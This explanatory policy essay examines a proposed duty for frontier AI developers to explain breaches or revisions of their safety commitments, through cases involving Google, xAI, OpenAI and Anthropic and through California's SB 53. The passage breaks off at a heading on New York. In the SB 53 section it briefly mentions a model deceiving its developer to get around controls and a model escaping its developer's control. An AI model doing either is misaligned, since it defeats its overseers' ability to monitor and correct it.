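# Mandatory public explanation when AI developers breach their own safety commitments

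## What would a duty to explain require, and of whom?

A duty to explain is a proposed legal obligation for companies that develop advanced AI. A company that breaks or changes a published safety promise would have to publish its reasons and a plan for putting things right. Some recent laws in the United States and the European Union already contain parts of this duty.

In its simplest form the proposal has five parts: an event that triggers the duty, a deadline, published reasons, a remediation plan and an addressee. The remediation plan is a dated statement of what the company will do to end a breach and prevent its return. The addressee is the person or body to whom the company owes the explanation, and from whom the public can expect a response. As a rule of law it might read: within 30 days of missing or changing a published safety commitment, a developer shall publish its reasons and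 a remediation plan and send both to the regulator. (The 30 days are only an illustration.)

The duty would fall on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, though each law defines that group differently. It would not apply to a hospital or software firm that merely uses a model, or to a developer that had made no safety commitments. Oddly, this means the company writes the standard it later has to answer for.

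### Where the commitments came from

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first joint set of promises, as voluntary commitments to the White House. The full text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), has eight points. Among other things, the companies promised to have testers attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"), to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and to publish a report on the capabilities, limits and safety tests of each significant new model. Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than anything then on the market. The companies intended to keep the commitments in force until regulation dealt with substantially the same issues.

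None of the eight points covers what a company should do if it falls short. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, written at the time for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien noted that the companies had also not explained how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model, and that it was unclear how much force the promises would have without legislation to back them.

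Later in 2023 developers began to publish longer documents of their own, called safety frameworks, which set out how they will test for severe risks and what they will do at each level of risk. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea, and Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. Most frameworks use thresholds. The company names an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving people with basic technical training significant help in making a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. Once a model has the ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it releases the model or, in some frameworks, before it develops the model further. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a framework in December 2025. Nine had set conditions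 for halting a release and eight for halting development.

Between those two dates, the practice became a joint promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Zhipu.ai and the large American developers, agreed to publish a framework by the next summit, in France. According to AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to adhere to the resulting commitments, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the threshold. Four more companies joined later.

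The Seoul text already contains a small duty to explain. The signatories expected that their approaches might change and promised to be open about this, "including their reasons, through public updates". That clause covers changes to an approach but not failures to follow it. The signatories also promised public transparency about implementation, except where the information would increase risk or give away commercial secrets. Neither promise sets a deadline for explaining a lapse or mentions a remediation plan, and both are voluntary.

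### Breach, revision and dispute

Under the duty, a safety commitment is a specific promise about safety that a developer has made in public, in its framework or elsewhere. Much of what developers publish is too loose to qualify. The last of the eight White House points commits companies to building AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, and it is hard to imagine what would count as a breach. The version of xAI's framework that METR quotes lists steps the company "may" take on learning of an imminent threat, so it could take none of them without breaking a promise. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy contained a promise specific enough to check, which was to commission an outside review of the company's compliance about once a year.

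A breach is a failure to do what a commitment in force required. A revision is a change to the commitment itself, whether the change weakens, strengthens or clarifies it. People often confuse the two in public arguments. Suppose a developer called Larkfield has promised that, before it releases any new model, an outside laboratory will test whether the model can help with biological weapons.

If Larkfield releases a model on 1 March before the laboratory has started work, that is a breach, however good the reasons. The duty to explain is most useful in a case like this. Larkfield would have to publish why it went ahead and what it plans to do next, for instance that the laboratory will begin on 10 March and that Larkfield will withdraw the model if the laboratory has no results by 30 April.

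Now suppose that Larkfield announces in January, before it has a model to release, that its own staff will do the testing from now on. The change may well be for the worse, but Larkfield hasn't broken its promise, because it revised the promise before it fell due. Customers and governments also have some time to react. Larkfield would owe an explanation of its reasons. A remediation plan makes less sense because there is no breach to end. It would be more useful for Larkfield to describe what will replace the outside test.

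Suppose Larkfield instead makes the same revision on 20 March, after releasing the model without the test. The revision would not undo the breach, so the company would owe two explanations, one for the missed test and one for the change. Without a duty to explain, it might offer neither, and someone who compared the model with the revised framework in April would find no breach.

Finally, Larkfield may release an improved version of last year's model and say it is not a "new model", while outside experts think it clearly is. This is a dispute over what the promise meant. If Larkfield alone decides, it will conclude that it has nothing to explain. The duty therefore needs either someone else who can settle the meaning or a rule that the developer must publish its own interpretation when there is a serious dispute.

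Brittney Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, similarly sorts real cases into evading, ignoring and changing the rules. Drawing on the work of the Midas Project, which tracks these policies, she observes that no independent body exists to resolve disputes over wording before a model ships. Her category of changed rules does not separate changes made in advance from changes made after a failure, a difference that matters a good deal for a duty to explain.

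Disputes over whether a developer has breached a commitment are likely to be common, and so are revisions to the commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve frameworks, found commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether companies had kept them. Newer frameworks are fuller, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that they still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and clear decision authority. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards. If every revision triggered the duty, developers would have to publish a steady flow of explanations, some of them for minor changes.

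### Who can ask the next question

The duty would require a developer to publish a statement of why it broke or changed a commitment. The value of that explanation depends heavily on who is entitled to receive it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), the standard treatment of this point, discusses European Union institutions and defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court or an audit office, or one person, such as a minister or a journalist.

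This definition requires more than openness. A company that posts its reasons on a website has informed the public, but no particular body has to read them or can insist on an answer to a follow-up question. Bovens also requires that the actor could face consequences, whereas some scholars require only reporting and debate. Without that possibility, in his view, the actor is only engaged in "non-committal provision of information". Informal consequences such as bad publicity can be enough, and the forum does not have to impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power beyond criticism, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

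Bovens breaks the relation into seven elements. A duty to explain would supply roughly the first four.

| Element of accountability | Contribution of a duty to explain |
|---|---|
| A relation between an actor and a forum | Present if the law names an addressee |
| An obligation on the actor | The legal duty itself |
| Explanation and justification | The published reasons |
| Conduct to be explained | The breach or revision |
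| Questions from the forum | None, unless the addressee has power to demand answers |
| Judgement by the forum | None, unless the law requires a response |
| Possible consequences | Publicity; anything more must come from other rules |

Existing company procedures mostly handle breaches inside the firm. In the framework that METR quotes, OpenAI promises to investigate reported violations and take corrective action. G42, a developer in Abu Dhabi, sends serious cases to its own executive committee. Anthropic went further in the version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026, promising to release information periodically about internal reports of possible non-compliance, though it still chose what to release and when.

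Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applied Bovens's conditions to six arrangements for governing AI and graded the voluntary commitments of frontier developers "failing" for accountability, the lowest of four grades. Rost notes that when Anthropic revised its policy, no outside body could object, demand justification or impose consequences. Rost acknowledges that the grades are one analyst's judgement, but the comparison with medical devices is useful. Device manufacturers must report to the US Food and Drug Administration, advisory committees discuss the evidence in public, and the agency can recall a product.

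Rost's argument also contains a serious objection to the duty. If one company writes the standard, runs the tests and interprets the results, further disclosure by that company may add little, since no outsider is involved. This objection seems right if the duty ends with a post on the developer's own website. Requiring the developer to explain itself to an outsider with the power to ask questions would partly answer the objection, though the outsider would still depend on the developer for most of the facts.

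There is also some disagreement about who the forum should be. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which applies Bovens's account to machine learning, holds that a person harmed by blameworthy action is almost always entitled to demand an explanation. Safety frameworks deal with catastrophes that have not happened, so when a developer breaches one, there may be no injured person to demand an explanation. This is a practical reason for the law to name a standing body as the forum.

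### Fines, audits and incident reports

The duty overlaps with several other instruments, such as fines, and a law could combine them. A regulator normally has to establish a breach before it can fine a company, and the company can pay without ever giving its reasons. A duty to explain requires the company to give its own account early on, and the immediate consequence for the company is mostly embarrassment.

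*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for having outsiders check whether a company adheres to its own framework, because this is often unclear to everyone else. The duty to explain is weak here, since a developer that conceals a breach, or has not noticed one, will publish nothing. An auditor might find the breach, but the finding would not show the public why management acted as it did or commit management to a date for repair.

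Incident reports cover harmful or dangerous events, such as the theft of a model's weights, and are usually urgent. New York's RAISE Act requires them within 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules. An incident can happen to a developer that has kept all its promises. Larkfield's missed laboratory test, however, might hurt nobody, in which case no incident report would mention it.

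### Two older duties of the same kind

The governor of the Bank of England must send an open letter to the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the UK's finance minister, whenever inflation moves more than one percentage point away from its target. The Bank's *Exchange of letters between the Governor and the Chancellor regarding CPI Inflation* (2026) restates this rule. According to HM Treasury's *HMT open letters*, the governor should explain why inflation missed the target, what action is under way and how long the return to target should take, and must write again after three months if inflation is still more than one point off.

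Under "comply or explain", companies listed in London either follow each provision of a corporate governance code, first published in 1992, or publish their reasons for departing from it. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which maintains the code, expects an explanation to cover the background, the rationale, the risks and when the company intends to comply. Under the FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), investors decide whether the explanation is good enough.

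## How well have developers kept voluntary commitments, and what did they say when they did not?

Nobody knows what share of their safety promises AI developers have kept. Outsiders can see whether a company has published a report, but they can rarely see whether it ran a test properly or how well it guards its model weights. Two studies have still scored many promises, and a few cases show what companies say when they fall short or change their minds.

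### Sixteen companies and thirty indicators

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the first comprehensive check on the White House commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and applied them to 16 companies. Seven of these signed in July 2023, eight that September, and Apple in July 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation each time. They agreed on 75.6% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The team used only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

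The 16 companies scored 53.3% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The Forum members' average is more relevant to a duty to explain, because the duty would fall mainly on companies like them.

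The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary but 22.9% in their results. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which meets all three weight-security indicators in one of their tables but none in their text. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero. The next lowest average was 34.4%, for encouraging outsiders to report flaws, for example by paying rewards. The highest was 92.2%, for marking AI-generated sound and images, but this average is inflated because half the companies make no models that produce sound or images and received the points anyway.

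All 16 companies publicly described what their models can do, which also helps market them, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI received credit for publishing safety evaluations.

The 53% figure measures public evidence of compliance, not the share of promises kept. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company might guard its model weights well and sensibly say little about how. The scores can also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

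The study is better evidence of how well outsiders can check companies' compliance than of whether companies complied. Some 17 months after the first companies signed, Wang and colleagues could confirm only about half of what the signatories had promised. The White House had set up no mechanism to monitor the commitments. Some companies published accounts of how they had kept their promises, but the researchers sometimes disagreed. Salesforce, for example, claimed credit for a scheme that rewards people for finding security flaws, but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems. If a duty to explain relied on companies to identify their own breaches, they would judge themselves just as generously.

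### Twelve frameworks, and two that became weaker

The second study, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the promises themselves. The risk-management group SaferAI scored twelve safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored 34%, OpenAI's 33% and Cohere's 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best provision on each criterion from all twelve would have scored 54%. SaferAI describes the standard as aspirational, so a low score shows only that a company promised less than a mature industry would. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%.

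Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and a company that does not check its own compliance may not know when it has breached a commitment. Outside evaluators could also help a company discover a breach, but all twelve frameworks scored zero on promising to let them write their reports without interference.

SaferAI assumed that each company would follow its framework, so a company could score well and then ignore what it had written. SaferAI gives the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (another name for a system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests), although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. SaferAI also lists six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had published no framework despite promising at Seoul to do so. These breaches are about as clear as any could be, because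 the promise had a deadline and anyone can check whether a framework exists.

xAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, both revised their frameworks while the study was under way, which allowed SaferAI to compare the old and new wording. In February 2025 xAI's draft committed the company to having outside testers attack its safeguards. The final version, in August, said only that xAI "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. A promise to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases also became something xAI "may" do. The draft had contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version dropped. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. xAI could reply that a draft binds nobody, but the order of events is awkward: the company released a model that would have crossed its proposed line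 and then removed the line.

Google DeepMind's changes were subtler. The second version of its framework had two thresholds for hacking ability, with numerical benchmarks, and the third merged them into one looser definition. The third version dropped the example of a doubling in pace from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and referred to an "appropriate governance function" instead of naming three internal councils with a role in oversight. The company also allowed itself to weigh a model's risks against those already posed by competitors when deciding whether to release it. However, the framework covered a wider range of risks than any other in the study.

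SaferAI found no clear justification for the weaker wording in either case. It acknowledges that a company might simplify its public document while tightening its internal practice, or might have learned that an earlier promise was badly designed. Without published reasons, outsiders have little way to tell whether one of these explanations applies or the company simply backed away from its commitment.

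### Anthropic's list of its own lapses, October 2024

Anthropic gave the earliest detailed explanation of a breach, though nobody had accused it of one. On 15 October 2024, when it replaced the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it reported on its first review of how well it had followed that version. Anthropic (2026) still lists four shortfalls on its policy page, each with some account of the reason and the remedy.

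Anthropic had promised to test its models every three months, but its latest tests were three days late. It said the delay had allowed its staff to improve the tests. It had also replaced some provisional tests without updating the policy, although on one reading the policy required an update. Some tests had omitted standard techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as prompting it to reason step by step, and so might have underestimated what the model could do. The policy also called for a safety margin wide enough to allow for a sixfold scale-up of the model, but in one area of risk the tests had not been designed to establish that margin. Anthropic said nobody yet had techniques good enough to predict such a margin with confidence.

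A duty to explain would produce something close to this statement, which is specific and separates what happened from why. It also discloses one fault that outsiders could hardly have found, the missing techniques.

The remedies are less impressive. For three of the four shortfalls, Anthropic responded wholly or partly by changing the rule. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, removed the ambiguity about provisional tests, and replaced the sixfold margin with general requirements. Only the missing techniques led to a new practice, which was to track such gaps systematically. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic said it had learned that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance. Both lessons may be correct. Three days is a trivial delay, and a rule that makes people rush their tests is a poor one. But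 Anthropic itself chose which lapses to report, judged that they posed "minimal risk" and decided that looser rules were the right response. No outsider could question any of this before the new policy took effect.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, March to August 2025

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best-documented case of a company explaining itself under pressure. Google had promised three times to publish safety information about its models: in the White House commitments of July 2023, in a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed that October, and in the Seoul commitments of May 2024 (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). At Seoul, Google had also agreed to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments were involved in assessing its models' risks.

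On 25 March 2025 Google made the model available to anyone for free, without a model card. Eight days later a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that more safety documents were "forthcoming". According to a timeline in PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, the head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch the next day that Google had published no card because it considered the release "experimental". PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, so it is not a neutral source, but its dates for the main events match the press reports.

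The "experimental" label implied that Google had not really released Gemini 2.5 Pro and so had not broken its promise. That is hard to accept, because anyone could use the model and Google was advertising it as ahead of its rivals by "meaningful margins". The White House commitments covered new models more powerful than those already on the market, so by Google's own description they covered Gemini 2.5 Pro.

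Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager". A Google spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion the company had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". The card did not mention outside testing until 28 April, when Google added a reference to external testers without naming them. A longer technical report followed in June.

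The British government had co-hosted the Seoul summit, and in July a member of parliament asked the responsible department for its assessment of Google's compliance. The minister replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, and that its AI Security Institute was talking to the major developers about their frameworks (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). Because the commitments were voluntary, the department had no legal power to demand an explanation.

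On 29 August PauseAI published an open letter to Google from 60 members of both houses of the UK parliament. TIME reported that the signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary. They accused Google of a "troubling breach of trust". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) summarises their requests. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it and to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, because the original promises had neither defined deployment nor set a deadline. They also asked Google to name, for each release, the governments and other outsiders who had tested the model and to say when they had done so.

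Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outsiders, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. This answered a question Fortune had asked in April, nearly five months earlier, but Google did not say whether the Institute had tested the model before its release. Nolan reports no response to the request for a timetable.

Pressure from the press may have led Google to publish the card, but Google had said from its first statement that the documents were coming, and nobody outside the company knows when it would have published them otherwise. The evidence that pressure worked is stronger for the details about external testing, which Google added in stages and only after people had asked.

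Other companies' safety reports were also late or brief that spring. Nolan and Kahn mention that OpenAI published the system card for Deep Research, its research agent, weeks after releasing the product, and that critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 too thin. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" because other OpenAI models outperformed it on many tests. That argument is better than Google's, since the White House promise on reporting applied only to models that advanced the state of the art. OpenAI also said openly that it would not publish a report, so people could dispute its reason.

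### OpenAI's missing line, April 2025

In the same month, OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, with a list of the main changes. The original, from December 2023, had promised that OpenAI would test both its models and versions of them trained further for particular kinds of misuse. Such tests give some idea of how dangerous a determined attacker could make a model. The new version required testing these further-trained versions only for models whose weights OpenAI intended to release.

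Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out publicly that this change was missing from the list. OpenAI was entitled to revise the commitment and may have had good reasons, which it could have explained in two sentences. For example, the test is arguably less important when a developer does not publish the weights, because outsiders then have far less opportunity to retrain the model.

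An incomplete list of changes can be worse than no list, because readers will probably trust it instead of comparing the documents themselves. Adler noticed the omission because he knew the old framework well, but few readers outside the company would have. SaferAI found that OpenAI had also dropped the original framework's promise of a dedicated effort to identify new categories of risk. OpenAI had written in 2023 that its existing categories were "almost certainly not exhaustive".

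### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause, February 2026

The most consequential revision so far also came with the fullest explanation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment, whatever its competitors did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic withdrew that commitment on 24 February 2026.

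Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the reason. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused to build better safeguards while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The world might then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic therefore separated its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever others do, from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. It wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

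Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model, it promises to hold back its own until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It also promises to hold back if it has strong evidence that all its rivals at that level can make such a case, but it cannot yet match them. Anthropic no longer promises to wait in a close race where at least one rival is careless, a situation it considers likely enough to prepare for.

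The objections to the change are fairly serious. One concerns standards that depend on other companies' behaviour. Several frameworks already had such clauses, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that if one developer lowers its standards, the baseline falls for everyone else, so standards can decline across the industry without any company having decided that they should. Anthropic's reasoning may be sound for a single company, but every other developer can use it too.

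Another objection is that the promise had value because it was supposed to hold when keeping it became difficult. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast". He replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might give up key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. Karnofsky is right about that, so the change was a revision, not a breach. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which one company pauses while the others press on, "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before the circumstances that were meant to justify doing so. A recipient of Anthropic's explanation with the power to ask questions might have wanted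 to know whether the company expected to fall short of the old standard soon, and on which safeguards.

Anthropic replaced the firm promise with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published set of goals for its safety work. In its policy, Anthropic describes these goals as "not hard commitments" and says it will publicly assess how far it has met them. It says it will try not to lower goals simply because it has failed to reach them. It also commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, which should cover any missed goals and any notable departures from the safeguards described in the previous report.

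In an unusual exchange, Anthropic gave up a promise to stop and took on a promise to explain, which amounts to a private version of the duty. There is little evidence so far of how well this will work. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two of its goals, launching some ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. As of late May, its public log of updates mentioned no missed goals. Reporting success is easy, so the promise will not really be tested until Anthropic misses an important goal.

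The explanation of the change also had gaps. Anthropic promises to record the differences between versions in a change log, but the entry for this version, by far the largest revision, is two sentences that call it a comprehensive rewrite and refer the reader to a separate post. Smaller updates before and after it came with a marked-up copy showing each alteration, but the policy page has none for this one. A reader could follow the main argument for the change without learning, for example, that Anthropic had dropped its promise to publish periodic information about internal reports of non-compliance. It now says only that it "may" give public notice when it has confirmed a report and the matter involves a material safety risk.

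### Who explained, and when

Some companies reported a lapse themselves, some gave reasons after journalists asked, some gave reasons when they revised a commitment, and some were silent. In the table, "silent" means that the company gave no clear public reason for the particular breach or change when it happened. It may have given one later or to a smaller audience.

| Case | Type | Response | First explanation |
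|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four lapses, 2024 | Breach, partly a matter of interpretation | Self-reported | At its first compliance review |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Breach, disputed by Google | Explained after press inquiry | Nine days after release |
| OpenAI's tests of specially trained models, April 2025 | Revision | Silent | None in its list of changes |
| xAI's Grok 4, July 2025 | Breach | Silent | None with the release |
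| xAI's framework, August 2025 | Revision | Silent | None with the new version |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | Revision | Silent | None for the weaker wording |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, February 2026 | Revision | Explained on revision | Same day |

Seven cases are too few for percentages, and they are not a fair sample. Except for Anthropic's own list, they all concern things an outsider could notice, such as a missing document or an altered sentence. A company that skipped an internal test and told nobody would not appear in the table. Public evidence cannot show whether the number of silent breaches is zero or large.

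Both of the full explanations came from Anthropic. They show that a developer can publish a detailed account of a lapse or a change without obvious damage to its business or to security. They also suggest that, without a duty to explain, the public gets explanations only from companies inclined to give them. This is somewhat unfair to those companies, because critics can indefinitely quote the four lapses Anthropic recorded, while a rival that has never reviewed its own compliance has no recorded lapses to quote. A duty that applied to every developer would remove part of the disadvantage of being candid.

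The cases also suggest where a duty to explain would make the most difference. It might have changed little for Google, which, given 30 days to respond, would have published its card before the deadline and then owed a short statement on why the card was late. But Google would have had to settle on one reason and defend it, instead of offering "experimental" to one news outlet and "forthcoming" to another. The duty would have made more difference to the revisions by OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Staff at each company knew what had been altered and presumably why, so they could have written it down with little effort. The public had to compare two long documents line by line to find the changes, and even then the reasons were missing.

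The companies' responses almost entirely lacked two parts of the proposed duty. None published a dated remediation plan, and none owed its explanation to a particular body. Google came closest to a plan by saying that its report was on the way, but it gave no date, and Anthropic's fixes in 2024 were mostly amendments to the policy. Google answered journalists when it chose to, and 60 parliamentarians could only write it a letter. All of these promises were voluntary. Even Anthropic's 2026 policy is separate from the document the company uses to meet California's requirements. The later disputes over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, concerned frameworks that the law had made binding.

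## What do existing laws require after a breach or a revision?

Since 1 January 2026, a large AI developer that breaches its own safety framework has broken California law. New York will apply the same rule from January 2027 and Illinois from January 2028. All three states require developers to publish a reason when they materially change their frameworks. None requires a developer to announce that it has breached its framework, although independent auditors in Illinois will have to report material lapses. In the European Union, companies that sign a voluntary code agree to record their breaches, the reasons and sometimes a remediation plan, but they do not have to publish that record.

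### California makes the framework binding

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies mainly to "large frontier developers". These companies have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a general-purpose model, and they and their affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion of damage. The definition covers only harm that involves the model giving expert help with a weapon such as a biological one, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

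Because the law requires developers to "comply with" their own safety commitments, the state's Attorney General can now take a developer to court for skipping a promised test. Before 2026, the developer risked little more than bad publicity.

The framework must cover ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside testers and the protection of model weights. However, the law lets the developer decide most of the content. For example, a developer must describe its approach to outside testing, but it apparently does not have to commit to any particular test. If a developer commits to little in its framework, the framework is difficult to breach.

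The duty to comply also covers only the framework. The White House and Seoul commitments remain voluntary, as do promises a company makes in a blog post or a separate policy. For example, if Anthropic broke a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would not automatically break the law.

### Thirty days to justify a change

A large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and "a justification for that modification within 30 days", or face a penalty. This rule would probably have required developers to explain some of the changes they made silently in 2025. OpenAI, for instance, would have found it hard to argue that dropping its tests of specially trained models was immaterial.

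The California Legislature did not define "material" or "justification", so the developer is the first to decide whether a change is material and what counts as a justification. One sentence might satisfy the rule. The developer does not have to list its changes, mark them up against the old text or describe what will replace a lost safeguard.

A developer can also change the framework first and explain later. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary company that promised an outside laboratory test before each release, made that promise in its California framework. It could drop the promise on 28 February, release an untested model on 1 March and publish its reasons on 30 March, when the model would already have been in public use for four weeks.

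It is not entirely clear which version of a framework binds a developer during those 30 days. Since the law requires the framework to be public, the published text probably applies until the company replaces it. Otherwise, a company accused of a breach could claim that it had already changed the rule internally.

The developer publishes the justification on its website, and the law doesn't specify a recipient. The Attorney General can sue a developer that publishes no justification, but nobody is assigned to read the reasons, ask about them or respond.

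### No duty to admit a breach

SB 53 has no equivalent rule for breaches. If Larkfield leaves its framework unchanged and releases the model on 1 March without the promised test, it has failed to comply with its framework, and the Attorney General could sue. But Larkfield does not have to announce the breach, give its reasons or set a date for the test.

The public might still learn of the breach from the transparency report that a developer must publish by the day it releases a model. This report can form part of the system card. A large developer has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". Larkfield would therefore have to disclose that no outside laboratory had tested the model, and a reader who compared the report with the framework could work out that Larkfield had broken its commitment.

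Many other breaches would not show up this way. The report must include "other steps taken to fulfill the requirements of the frontier AI framework", but that requirement doesn't cover steps the company skipped.

The deadline for this report would have made Google's position on Gemini 2.5 Pro harder to defend. Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available for others to use, whatever label it attaches. Google might have relied on an exception for models shared mainly for development or evaluation, but that would be difficult to argue about a free product for the general public.

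If Larkfield dropped its promise on 20 March, after the release, it would have until 19 April to publish a justification of the change alone. It could describe the merits of in-house testing without mentioning that it had already broken the promise.

#### False statements and silence

The law also prohibits a large developer from making materially false or misleading claims about whether it has implemented and followed its framework. It exempts claims that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim can still be unlawful.

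The good-faith exception is useful when the wording of a promise is in dispute. Larkfield's staff might sincerely believe, on reasonable grounds, that an improved version of last year's model is not a "new model", and say publicly that the company has kept its promise. If a court later disagreed, the statement would not be a violation. Missing the test could still be a violation, because the exception covers only statements.

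These rules give a company that knows it has breached its framework a reason to keep quiet. Admitting the breach gives the Attorney General evidence, while claiming to have complied risks a second violation. Silence avoids both problems, unless the transparency report is so selective that a court would find it misleading. A developer that redacts part of a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the need for secrecy allows, but it has no similar duty to explain why it broke a commitment in that document.

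The company may redact text where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must keep the full text for five years.

#### What the state may learn

State officials may learn of a breach that a company has concealed from the public, because employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report violations to the Attorney General, and the company must not retaliate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the resulting reports with their directors every quarter.

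Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. A missed test would rarely count, because an incident must involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The one exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls and this materially increases catastrophic risk, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. Developers also send the Office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

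The California Legislature exempted these incident reports, risk summaries and employee reports from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, and the Attorney General will do the same for employee reports. The public would not learn from these publications which developer had breached its framework, or why.

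A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can seek it. For the smallest company in that group, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The law does not specify how to count violations, so a developer that skipped five tests may have committed one violation or five. Frontier developers with lower revenue must publish a basic transparency report and must not make false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause does not apply to them.

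### New York copies the gap and leaves a way to fill it

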